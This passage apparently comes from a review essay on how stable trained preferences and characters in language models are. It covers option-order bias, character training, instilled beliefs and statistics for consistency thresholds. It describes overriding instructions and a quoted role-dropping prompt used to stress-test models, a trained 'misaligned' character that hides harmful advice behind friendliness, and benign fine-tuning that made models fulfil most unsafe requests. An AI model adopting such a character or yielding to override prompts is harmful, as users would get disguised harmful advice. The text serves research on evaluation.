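For many questions, these models may have learned to choose an option by its number instead of its content. When Liu and colleagues changed the prompt to ask "Which statement is closer to your own view?", the results changed only slightly. But when they reversed the order of the options, the trend usually reversed too, so that more Democratic training data led to more Republican answers.

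The models showed this habit on unrelated tasks too. On WinoGrande, a set of language puzzles with two numbered options, the Llama models chose option 1 between 13 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on their opinion training. Option 1 is the correct answer to 51 per cent of the puzzles.

A habit of favouring certain answer numbers could also look like a general opinion. On 67 per cent of the covered religion questions, the evangelicals' answer has a higher number than the other group's. A model that always favoured the higher number would have an agreement score of 0.67 on those questions without having learned anything about religion. If the uncovered questions are similar, some of the movement on them may have the same cause.

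Option numbers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, smaller models trained on the Llama models' answers to maths problems, general-knowledge questions and WinoGrande puzzles. They picked up a little of their teachers' lean, even from the maths solutions, which have no numbered options. Pairs of teachers with opposite leans differed by an average of 62.8 points on covered questions, while the smaller models trained on their answers differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points.

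Reversing the options also changed the answers of three instruction-tuned models that had not been through the opinion training. They answered the reversed version differently from the other versions on 47 to 51 per cent of questions. The opinion training may therefore have made an existing weakness worse.

### Variation between seeds

Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiment with two more seeds, which changed the order of the examples, the starting values of the trained weights and the samples in GRPO. Amplification appeared with all three seeds. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and path. Scores varied less after SFT and DPO (0.012 to 0.023) than after SFT alone (0.023 to 0.042).

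These figures describe the overall score, and individual answers could vary more. Two runs that each agree with the Democrats on 75 of 100 questions have the same agreement score, but they could answer as many as 50 of the 100 differently. The assignment of answers to examples also stayed the same across seeds, so the runs don't show how much a new random assignment would change the results.

### The same lean with different histories

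Two models with the same agreement score may not be equally easy to move. To test this, Liu and colleagues used 297 versions of Llama, whose first stage had been SFT on only Republican, evenly mixed or only Democratic answers. They tried to push each one towards the opposing group in five ways:

- a statement in the prompt that endorses the opposing answer
- an instruction that overrides the question and demands the opposing answer
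- a steering vector added to the model's internal activity
- halving the change in the weights from the last stage of training
- further fine-tuning on 40 examples of the opposing group's answers to other questions

Among models that ended on the Republican side after two stages, the overriding instruction flipped 10 per cent of answers if the first stage had been neutral and 2 per cent if it had been Republican. Further fine-tuning flipped 36 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's stability depends on its history as well as its current score.

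But they didn't match the two groups on final score. Any model below 0.4 counted as Republican, whether it scored 0.02 or 0.38. The groups also had different training. The 15 models with a neutral start had final mixtures of at most 40 per cent Democratic answers. The 23 with a Republican start included 11 that went through GRPO, some on mostly Democratic rewards, and stayed Republican. These 11 probably had firm preferences to begin with.

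Separating the results by the method used in the second stage makes the comparison fairer. Each cell shows the share of answers that flipped:

| Second stage | Overriding instruction, neutral start | Overriding instruction, Republican start | Further fine-tuning, neutral start | Further fine-tuning, Republican start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13% | 5% | 17% | 19% |
| DPO | 10% | 2% | 50% | 24% |
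| GRPO | 6% | 0% | 42% | 18% |
| All | 10% | 2% | 36% | 20% |

The SFT row is the closest to a fair test, because both groups went through the same five final mixtures and a second round of SFT largely replaces the first preference. In that row, a Republican start did not make models more resistant to further fine-tuning. The whole gap between 36 and 20 per cent comes from the models trained with DPO or GRPO. A Republican start seemed to make models more resistant to the overriding instruction in all three rows, though the SFT comparison has only five models in each group.

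A model's history may matter here because it affects how strongly the model favours each answer. Suppose one model starts with even odds and another favours the Republican answer by 1,000 to 1. Ideal DPO on a corpus that is 60 per cent Republican would raise the odds of the Republican answer to 58 to 1 in the first model and 58,000 to 1 in the second. Both models would then have the same agreement score, but an instruction that made the opposing answer 100 times more likely relative to the Republican one would flip only the first model's answer.

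Results for models on the Democratic side fit this explanation better than the idea that a consistent history protects a preference. The overriding instruction flipped 39 per cent of answers after a neutral start, 14 per cent after a Democratic start and only 2 per cent after a Republican start, even though the models that started Republican had completely reversed their preference. Their new preference was less secure against changes to the weights, as expected, because the last stage of training had created it. Halving that stage's update flipped 59 per cent of their answers, compared with 1 per cent for models that had been Democratic throughout.

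Qwen and OLMo models also flipped more often under the overriding instruction after a neutral start (37 and 38 per cent) than after a one-sided start (17 per cent or less). These figures combine models with different final leans, so the groups compared are no better matched than Llama's.

A better test would compare models with different training histories but the same final score and similar odds on each question. If their flip rates still differed, the training history would have an effect that can't be seen in the answers alone. If the difference disappeared, developers could use the odds to judge how stable a preference is. They would still need to check the preference after later training, including training that gives the model a character, because 40 examples about other questions flipped a fifth or more of the answers in many of these models.

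## Training a character and testing whether it holds

Developers often want an assistant to show a character, such as warmth or curiosity, on every subject. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of a method for this in *Open Character Training*. They trained a separate version of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, for each of eleven characters, making 33 trained models. One character is sarcastic and another speaks in metaphors. A "loving" one cares for all living beings, a "flourishing" one puts humanity's good first, and a "misaligned" one hides harmful advice behind a friendly manner.

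### From a list of traits to training data

Each character starts as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous assistant's list includes statements that it is willing to tease people gently and joke about its own mistakes. Training then has two stages.

The first is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, has the constitution in its instructions and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution, and DPO trains it to prefer the larger model's answer in every pair. The training pairs don't include the constitution, so the small model has to learn the character from how the answers differ. The answers also differ in whatever else sets GLM's writing apart, and DPO reinforces those differences along with the character the developers wanted.

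In the second stage, introspection, the small model writes about itself with the constitution back in its instructions. It answers each of ten prompts a thousand times, including a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts, with the constitution removed, trains the model to describe and express the character unprompted.

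### Choosing between two traits

To see what this changed, Maiya and colleagues measured revealed preferences. They told the model to adopt one of two traits from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. They converted 25,000 such judgements into Elo ratings. With 10,296 possible pairs, each pair comes up only two or three times, but each trait appears in about 350 comparisons, which is enough for a reasonable rating.

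Before training, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87 and spread the traits' ratings much further apart. The training also suppressed traits opposed to the desired ones. For example, the loving and flourishing constitutions made arrogance less common, while the misaligned one made the models more argumentative and less remorseful.

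The rise to 0.87 shows that different models ended up with similar characters, but not that any one model's ranking is stable. To test stability, Maiya and colleagues repeated the test with three wordings, which told the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the trait that felt most like itself, or a trait at random. They chart the five traits that rose most and the five that fell most under each wording, but give no correlation between the wordings. The charted traits are the ones most likely to match across wordings, and most of the other 134 are left out.

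The instruction to choose randomly is a useful check, because every trait would get about the same rating if a model followed it. If a trained model still comes out as gentle, it probably isn't choosing between traits. It may be writing as it always does, while the judge picks whichever of the two traits is closer to the result. That would still be a disposition, and perhaps a very stable one, but calling it a "preference between traits" would be an overstatement. The judge is also the model that wrote the in-character answers for DPO, so its ratings may favor the kind of gentleness found in those answers. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judging may make their results partly circular.

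### Telling the model to drop the role

The next test checked whether added instructions could make the models drop their characters. The models answered 500 prompts, then answered them again with one of eight instructions added, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier predicted which of the eleven characters each answer came from. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high if it identifies most of each character's answers and makes few wrong predictions.

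On average, the trained characters held up best. Characters defined only by instructions often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Characters created with steering vectors held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

The comparison between training and prompting isn't quite fair, though. One of the eight instructions is to ignore earlier stylistic instructions and respond as the model normally would. A prompted model follows it by dropping the character, but a trained model has no stylistic instructions to ignore, and the character is now its normal manner. Another instruction, to try very hard to respond neutrally, requires the same thing of both models, so a trained model that stays sarcastic is failing to follow it. The published scores average over all eight instructions, so they don't separate a lasting character from a failure to follow instructions.

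Another test avoids this problem. The original model, before any character training, writes the first answer in a conversation. The trained model then has to respond to "Tell me more", with an answer in the old voice in front of it. These are the F1 scores for the second answer:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

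The introspection stage clearly helps the model keep its character when the earlier conversation suggests a different one. Maiya and colleagues didn't include prompted characters in this test, so it doesn't show whether training works better than prompting.

### Learning a belief from everyday reactions

Training data written in a character's voice may teach a model more than the voice. Wu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), using ideas from cognitive behavioural therapy. In Aaron Beck's theory, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they keep trying. The researchers chose three negative beliefs (worthless, unlovable and incapable) and their positive opposites. For each belief, they trained ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion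 parameters on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus.

They then tested the models on 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The model's choice is the reply to which it gives the highest average log-probability per token, so it doesn't write anything during the test. The main results use 60 items on topics the training didn't cover, such as how the model explains an event or copes with it.

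After training, the models chose the trained belief on 31 to 41 per cent of these items, up from 16.7 per cent, which is chance. They still chose a different belief on most items. Most of their choices were positive if the trained belief was positive and negative if it was negative. The trained belief made up about half of those choices, compared with the third expected from an even split among three beliefs. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

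As a control, Wu and colleagues measured how probable each reply was after the neutral prompt "Say something." and subtracted this from the reply's score. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6, and the model no longer clearly favoured the trained belief over others of the same kind. Most of the shift in that model therefore came from a higher probability of producing such sentences in any situation. This makes the disposition look stable across situations, but less like a belief that the model applies to each one.

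The effect on factual questions is better evidence that something deeper changed. Wu and colleagues added the option "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version of a model could answer correctly without it. In five pairs of trained models, the incapable version gave "I don't know" a probability of 10 to 20 per cent, and the capable version 3 to 4 per cent. The training data contained almost nothing about answering questions. But both versions were trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the incapable version's doubt and how much from the capable version's confidence.

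Standard self-report scales would not have detected most of this. Wu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questionnaires on self-esteem, loneliness, self-efficacy and neuroticism. The scores moved in the expected direction, but the scale that matched the trained belief moved the most for only one of the three pairs of beliefs in Qwen3 and for none in Llama. Someone using only these scales would have concluded that the training made the models generally gloomy or cheerful.

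The scales themselves may not be the problem. When Wu and colleagues rescored the answers using a method they added afterwards, the matching scale moved most for two of three pairs in both models. This is weak evidence, because if each pair had a one-in-three chance of a match, a model would get at least two matches by luck about a quarter of the time. Questionnaire ratings can also change when only the order of the statements changes, so small differences between scales are hard to trust.

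### Prompted and trained personality in conflict

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training and prompting more directly in *More Than Just Style*, using the Thinking and Feeling types from the Myers-Briggs personality test. Thinking stands for logic and consistency, and Feeling for empathy and personal values. They used DPO to train a Thinking version and a Feeling version of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also gave models trained for one type instructions for the other.

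Each model answered 46 questionnaire items and a range of situational tasks. In one task, the model picks between two machines after seeing one result from the first and three from the second. In another, it decides what an indirect reply to a yes-or-no question means, with "unclear" as one of the options. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Condition | Feeling answers on the questionnaire | Picks the less-tested machine | Calls the reply "unclear" |
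|---|---|---|---|
| No training or prompt | 63% | 74% | 24% |
| Feeling training | 83% | 31% | 72% |
| Thinking prompt | 9% | 79% | 3% |
| Feeling training and Thinking prompt | 11% | 66% | 33% |

Under the Thinking prompt, the Feeling training had almost no effect on the questionnaire. The last two rows differ by one answer out of 46. Yet under the same prompt, the trained model was 12 points less likely to pick the less-tested machine and 30 points more likely to call a reply unclear. The questionnaire is an especially poor test here because its items ask about the same Myers-Briggs Thinking preference that the prompt names, so the model only has to match the items to the prompt.

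Liu and colleagues report that training kept its influence under opposing prompts in 73.9 per cent of 138 comparisons. They count a result as retained unless adding the prompt reverses the direction of the trained model's shift from the original model. Shifts of zero also count as retained, and about a quarter of the 102 retained results involve one. The rule can also attribute the prompt's effect to training. For example, Thinking training raised Llama 3.2 3B's choice of a faster, more expensive journey from 31.9 to 32.4 per cent, and adding a Feeling prompt raised it to 100 per cent. The rule counts this result as retained, although the same prompt also raised the untrained model's choice to 100 per cent.

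A fairer test compares the trained and untrained models under the same opposing prompt, as in the last two rows of the table. The published figures allow this for all 42 comparisons that involve interpreting a text. The trained model still leaned in the direction of its training in 41 of them, although only 33 count as retained under the official rule. Some of these gaps are tiny, but on these tasks the evidence for a lasting effect is stronger than the headline figure suggests.

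Some lasting effects of training are not changes in personality. On a task about whether a speaker believes a claim, the Feeling version of Llama 3.1 8B answered "uncertain" 96 per cent of the time, and only 77 of its 1,009 answers followed the required one-word format. Feeling training may have made the model more doubtful or taught it a wordy style in which answers tend to open with "uncertain".

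### What a single set of tests would hide

The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B changed by less than two points in accuracy on school science, reading and arithmetic questions. But its accuracy on indirect replies fell from 58.5 to 23.6 per cent, because it called so many of them unclear. Thinking training instead raised accuracy on indirect replies to 70.5 per cent. A developer who trained a gentle character and checked only general ability would miss that the model had become worse at interpreting hints.

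The situational tasks would also be misleading on their own. In choices between gambles, a Thinking prompt almost eliminated the effect of the same model's Feeling training. Without the prompt, the trained model chose the riskier gamble 70 per cent of the time and the untrained model 54 per cent. With the prompt, the figures were 24 and 23 per cent. A study that used only gambles would therefore have supported the same conclusion as the questionnaire, that training doesn't last.

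Wu and colleagues' inventory of situations has a different limitation, because a training method that gives stable results on it can give erratic results on another evaluation set. They trained Llama 3.1 8B three times with different seeds, and the average shift towards the trained belief was similar each time, at 23.3, 22.2 and 20.6 points. But when a user pushed back, the incapable version abandoned its answer more often than the capable one by 37, 11 and 47 points in the same three runs. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, that difference was practically zero.

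The role the model plays during the test also matters. Wu and colleagues trained their models to speak as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When they removed the instruction to play this role, or told the model that it was a helpful assistant, the shift on the inventory fell to between 44 and 88 per cent of its original size. Testing only in the training role would therefore overstate the shift that users of an assistant would see.

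### Harmful answers after harmless training

None of these tests changes the model's weights after the character has been trained. In practice, people often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes. In the models trained on survey opinions, later training flipped some answers, at rates that varied with training history. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studied how fine-tuning affects another learned preference, the tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

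They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two widely used sets of general questions and answers, that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset five times, using a different random seed each time. Each run lasted five epochs (passes through the data), and they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after every epoch. They then gave the model 440 unsafe requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and measured the share it fulfilled.

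Harmful answers rose substantially in every combination, though nothing in the data encouraged them. The size of the rise varied with the seed. The gap between seeds was widest for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where one run fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests and another 82 per cent. Some of that gap may come from random sampling of the answers. With 440 requests, sampling alone would spread five scores over at most about 5 points on average. The 9-point gap is well above that, but the widest of many gaps tends to be larger than average by chance.

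Temperature had a smaller effect. The Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have found the reverse. Temperature made no visible difference in the Mistral models.

To test whether the new content or training itself caused the increase in harmful answers, Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Harmful answers then rose far less, which suggests that the content or style of the original answers in Dolly and Alpaca causes most of the increase. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the versions they link to have the names that Meta and Mistral use for models without that tuning. If they used those versions, part of the increase may have come from the models learning to answer requests of any kind, rather than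 losing a habit of refusing.

The result also doesn't hold in every case. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, harmful answers became less common, probably because OpenAI adds its own safety measures.

### One run and one checkpoint

A developer who compares two training methods usually trains one model with each and reports which scores better. Suppose that runs of the same method differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what a 9-point range across five runs implies. If method A gives 5 points fewer harmful answers than method B on average, B will still score better about 19 per cent of the time when each method is run once. Averaging five runs of each reduces this to about 2 per cent. Asking the same two models more questions would not help much, because it reduces the randomness in their answers but not the variation between training runs.

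The choice of checkpoint can also reverse a conclusion. When Llama trained on its own answers to the Dolly questions, it was safer than the original model after one epoch but slightly less safe than the original by the end of training. Researchers who stopped after one epoch could have recommended the method as a safety measure. Earlier studies of ordinary fine-tuning have produced conflicting results on whether more epochs make a model more harmful, and differences in which checkpoints were tested may be one reason.

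Extra runs are expensive, and Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model would be worth more than one run on each of five. Which is better depends on the claim. Maiya and colleagues trained 33 combinations of model and character, so bad luck in a single run is unlikely to explain an advantage that appears on average across all of them. But with one published model per combination, they can't say whether a poetic Qwen is really less stable than a sarcastic one. Liu and colleagues used one seed throughout. Their Thinking and Feeling versions moved in opposite directions on many tasks and in several models, which is unlikely to be chance, but the size of any one gap, such as the 12 points on the machine task, could easily change in a second run.

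## What a ninety per cent threshold shows

A rule such as "a preference is stable if it is consistent in 90 per cent of prompts" turns a measurement into a pass or a fail. The 90 per cent figure is a convention, and published studies use several other cut-offs for similar purposes. A pass means little unless readers know what the researchers counted and how many separate questions they asked.

### Where the cut-offs come from

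Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, explicitly argue for a nine-in-ten rule. At IBM Research Brazil, they asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model "sure" if at least nine answers were identical. They had in mind uses such as customer service, where two customers who ask the same question should get the same reply.

They chose the cut-off by working out how reliable a guesser must be to reach each option practically every time. They considered six out of ten too weak, because it takes a success rate of only 93 per cent, and ten out of ten excessive, because it takes more than 99.99 per cent. They chose nine out of ten, which takes about 99 per cent, and so call their rule "0.99-consistency".

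That name is misleading because, although a model that gives its usual answer 99 per cent of the time will almost always pass, less consistent models often pass too. A model with a true rate of 80 per cent has a 38 per cent chance of giving nine or ten identical answers out of ten.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, use a stricter rule. They study whether models detect text that someone has inserted into their replies, so they needed questions on which each model already had a firm answer. They had GPT-5 write questions about everyday choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and removed duplicates, which left 1,527. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option in all seven rewordings.

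The table shows how often a two-option question would pass each rule, assuming its answers are independent. The last column gives the rule needed to support a claim of "above 90 per cent".

| True rate of the usual answer | Nine of ten | Seven of seven | 29 of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 80% | 38% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 74% | 48% | 5% |
| 95% | 91% | 70% | 23% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 93% | 75% |

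Requiring the same choice in all seven rewordings rejects about half of the questions on which a model's true rate of making that choice is 90 per cent. The rule is even stricter if the inconsistency comes from one wording. If a model always picks coffee in six rewordings but only 30 per cent of the time in the seventh, it averages 90 per cent but passes only 30 per cent of the time.

However, the rule may not catch a model that chooses options by their position. In the instructions for generating the rewordings, every example about coffee and tea puts coffee first. If the finished rewordings also kept each question's options in the same order, a model that always picked the first option would pass every question.

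Other cut-offs suit other purposes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) keeps a question if the most common item appears in at least 80 per cent of 50 answers. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates stability from ten samples and describes its threshold as approximate, because the margin of error can reach 31 percentage points. Ten samples are still enough for this method, because it mainly has to separate rates near zero from rates above 80 per cent.

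### Ninety per cent of what

Suppose researchers ask a model 100 questions ten times each, and report that it prefers honesty to tact "90 per cent of the time". That could mean at least three things:

| What the 90 per cent refers to | Fewest answers for honesty, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All answers | 900 |
| Questions on which honesty wins a majority | 540 |
| Questions on which honesty wins at least nine runs of ten | 810 |

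The middle figure is so low because six answers out of ten are enough for a majority, and six on each of 90 questions make 540. Conversely, a model that chooses honesty 90 per cent of the time on every question meets the first standard but will probably fail the third, because only about 74 of the 100 questions will reach nine out of ten.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a real case of this ambiguity. The developers of one model sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts but reported only how many prompts had at least one bad response, so readers can't work out how many responses were bad. If 33 prompts had a bad response, about 90 per cent of prompts would be clean, but the share of clean responses could be anywhere from 90 to 98 per cent.

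A high average over questions can also hide some that a model answers at random. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight models choose between films, repeated comparisons ten times at temperature 0, and required an average consistency of at least 0.95. They set this threshold before the analysis, so they could not adjust it to fit the results. But in ten random choices between two films, the more common choice averages 62 per cent, so a model could choose at random on about 13 per cent of the film pairs and still be expected to pass.

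All eight models passed, with averages from 0.959 to 1. Jee and Shaw then tested four of them with other questions. Three questions asked which film the model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste, and the resulting rankings correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.88. Rankings based on which film the model would recommend to a general audience correlated with those at only 0.26 to 0.31. The low correlation need not be a contradiction, since a recommendation is a different question, but a high score on repeats would not have predicted it.

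### Two models that both score ninety per cent

Two models could each choose honesty over tact in 90 per cent of all answers. Model A might choose honesty with a probability of 0.9 on every question, while Model B always chooses it on 90 per cent of the questions and never on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rate for honesty | 90% | 90% |
| Questions on which all eight runs choose honesty | 43% | 90% |
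| Agreement rate | 82% | 100% |
| Kappa between two runs | 0 | 1 |

For model A, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The probability that two of its answers to the same question match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two models with these overall rates would agree equally often by chance, so model A has a kappa of zero. Its answer to a question once doesn't help predict whether it will favour honesty more or less than usual on that question next time.

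Once someone has asked model B each question, its answers are completely predictable, whereas model A could give a tactful answer to any question. Whether that makes model B more trustworthy depends on when it chooses tact. If it does so only when a blunt answer would endanger someone, it may be applying a sensible rule. If it does so whenever it writes a news article, an evaluation with few news articles would miss the problem, and a user who writes only news articles would always get tactful answers.

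Researchers who test agents often measure the second row of the table directly and call it pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, cites an earlier benchmark on which GPT-4o completed 60 per cent of tasks in one attempt but only 25 per cent in all eight. The second figure would have been below 2 per cent if GPT-4o had been equally reliable on every task, like model A, and 60 per cent if it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others, like model B.

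### How much a run of successes shows

Even on a single question, ten answers reveal surprisingly little about the true choice rate. If a model chooses an option in 10 runs out of 10, the lowest rate that isn't ruled out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a run 5 per cent of the time:

rate¹⁰ = 0.05, so rate = 0.74

A score of ten out of ten therefore supports only the claim that the rate is above 74 per cent. For nine out of ten, the lowest passing score under Pinhanez and colleagues' rule, the figure is 61 per cent. A model needs 29 successes out of 29 to support the claim that its rate is above 90 per cent, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

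A rule of 29 out of 29 would fail even a model with a true rate of 99 per cent a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure in 46 runs gives the same protection against rates of 90 per cent or lower, and the 99 per cent model then passes 92 per cent of the time. The 17 extra runs per question may be worthwhile if each failure would lead someone to retrain a model.

The usual textbook interval is unreliable here because it assumes a bell curve, an assumption justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). For ten successes out of ten, it runs from 100 to 100 per cent, as if there were no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. A common alternative is the Wilson interval, which runs from about 83 to 94 per cent for 90 successes on 100 independent prompts, so the true rate could be above or below 90.

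### When a hundred prompts are only twenty-nine

Those 100 prompts are rarely independent. They may be 20 questions in five rewordings each, and a model that fails one wording of a question is more likely to fail the others. The standard correction is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (prompts per question − 1) × within-question correlation

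The correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. If it is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the 100 prompts carry as much information as about 29 independent ones (100/3.4). The Wilson interval then widens to between 74 and 97 per cent. This interval is approximate, but much more accurate than one that ignores the repetition.

In real evaluations the loss is often larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each of 120 prompts, and measured a correlation of only 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. That still gives a design effect of 5.90, so the answers count as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about industrial maintenance, each underlying rule produced about 45 questions, with correlations of around 0.9. Correcting for this increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage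 points.

Repeating the same questions can't make up for having too few of them. If repeated answers to a question have a correlation of r, they count as at most 1/r independent answers, however many times researchers repeat the question. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models judged the same items ten times, so the ten judgements counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

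Models A and B are the two extremes. Model A's correlation is zero, so ten runs on each of ten questions give as much information as one run on each of 100 questions. With a correlation of one, Model B's 100 runs give only as much information as one run on each of the ten questions.

Repeating a question is still the right way to measure a model's rate on that question, but it is a mistake to use the repeats as evidence about questions the model wasn't asked. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) found that its estimates for individual questions settled after about 20 samples, and used 30 to be safe.

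In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, on the wider population of similar questions. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran every task five times and states that its interval covers only the variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. An interval of that kind would have no width for model B, which scores exactly 90 per cent every time on the same 100 questions. As an estimate for new questions, however, that result has a range of about 83 to 94 per cent.

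### How close a preference is to tipping

A choice rate can also show how much pressure a preference would withstand. In the Thurstonian model, which *Utility Engineering* uses to fit utilities, the rate depends on the gap between two utilities, measured in standard deviations of their difference. A rate of 90 per cent corresponds to a lead of 1.28 standard deviations. Suppose a new context, such as a Reddit post, makes the other option more attractive by one standard deviation:

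| Original choice rate | Lead (standard deviations) | Choice rate after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 23% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 37% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 61% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 98% |

A 99 per cent preference has nearly twice the lead of a 90 per cent preference, so preferences at the threshold are among the easier ones to disrupt. A shift of 1.28 standard deviations would reduce a 90 per cent preference to 50 per cent, but a 99 per cent preference only to 85 per cent.

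A short run of trials can't distinguish a 90 per cent rate from a higher one. A model that chooses an option 90 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of choosing it ten times out of ten. Where developers give access to the probabilities behind each answer, researchers can calculate the preferred option's lead directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of trials.

In *Robots in the City* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models compared images showing a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. When the researchers repeated a comparison with the images in the same positions, the models made the same choice 81 and 82 per cent of the time. With the positions swapped, the figures fell to 74 and 75 per cent. One side won about 95 per cent of trials between the delivery robot and the humanoid, and at least 92 per cent of choices in that comparison stayed the same after the swap. The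 delivery robot and no robot were nearly level, and only 52 and 61 per cent of choices between them stayed the same. Jee and Shaw likewise found that the few inconsistent answers about films came mostly from comparisons between films of similar strength.

The prediction assumes that context moves every preference by a similar amount, which needn't be true. A model might prefer one charity 99 per cent of the time in plain questions, then switch to the other if the user mentions a religious belief. A strong preference is harder to shift with general pressure, but a reason that bears directly on the choice can still easily reverse it.

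### Keeping only the questions that pass

Researchers often use a threshold to select questions for a later experiment, which makes the model's answers to those questions look more stable than they are. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of giving its usual answer on every question. Under the nine-of-ten rule, 38 per cent of the questions pass, and on those the model gives its usual answer 93 per cent of the time on average. If the researchers run the same questions again, the average falls to 80 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed. The first average was higher because the rule selected the questions on which the model happened to give its usual answer more often.

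This makes the results of *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) harder to interpret. In that study, models chose between directions for future research, and the paper classed some of their disagreements with human authors as stable. Under four variations of the prompt, the models kept between 66.9 and 80.5 per cent of these disagreements on average. The new prompts probably caused some of the losses, but others could have appeared even if the researchers had repeated the original prompt. A new set of repeats with the original prompt would show how many.

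Selection also makes comparisons between models unfair. In the prefill experiment, 673 of the 1,527 questions passed for Gemini 3 Flash and only 346 for DeepSeek V3. About 24 would pass if the answers were coin tosses, so most of these questions reflect some regularity. Each model was then tested only on the questions where its own preferences were firmest, and Wang and colleagues warn that the results aren't directly comparable between models. They also dropped models with fewer than 327 passing questions. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the results from the eight remaining models weak evidence of how stable preferences are in general.

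One remedy is to select questions using some runs and measure them on others. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from their one-word answers, chooses its most informative questions using half of the samples, scores them on the other half, and then swaps the halves. The selected questions did better than random ones, but only four of the first ten questions chosen were the same for both halves. A list of a model's most stable questions could depend just as much on which runs were used to select them.

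Using the same questions for every model helps with comparisons. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) analyses only prompts for which every model has at least 30 valid answers, because its filter removed far more answers from base models than from fine-tuned ones. A similar rule for stability would keep only the questions on which every model's preferences are stable. The comparison would be fair but would overstate the models' consistency, so the report should also include the excluded questions.

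### Consistent and wrong

A consistent model is predictable, but its answers may still be bad, which is easy to see when the questions have a correct answer. In Pinhanez and colleagues' tests at a low temperature, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer at least nine times to 98 per cent of the questions in a general-knowledge exam. It was consistently right on 80 per cent of the exam and consistently wrong on 18 per cent.

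Consistency was a better indicator of correctness for a less consistent model. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3 8B was "sure" on only 25 per cent of the questions, but it answered 93 per cent of those correctly, compared with 52 per cent overall. Llama 3.3 70B was "sure" on almost all the questions, so its accuracy on those was practically the same as its overall accuracy.

*Notes2Skills* (2026) gives an extreme example. Three systems chose actions for 22 files, with five calls per file, and each system chose the same action every time it saw the same file. But their kappas for agreement with the correct actions were 0.09, 0.00 and 1.00, and the study uses these to show that repeatable output can still be wrong. Even the system that got all 22 files right has a Wilson interval from 85 to 100 per cent, because repeated calls don't add new files.

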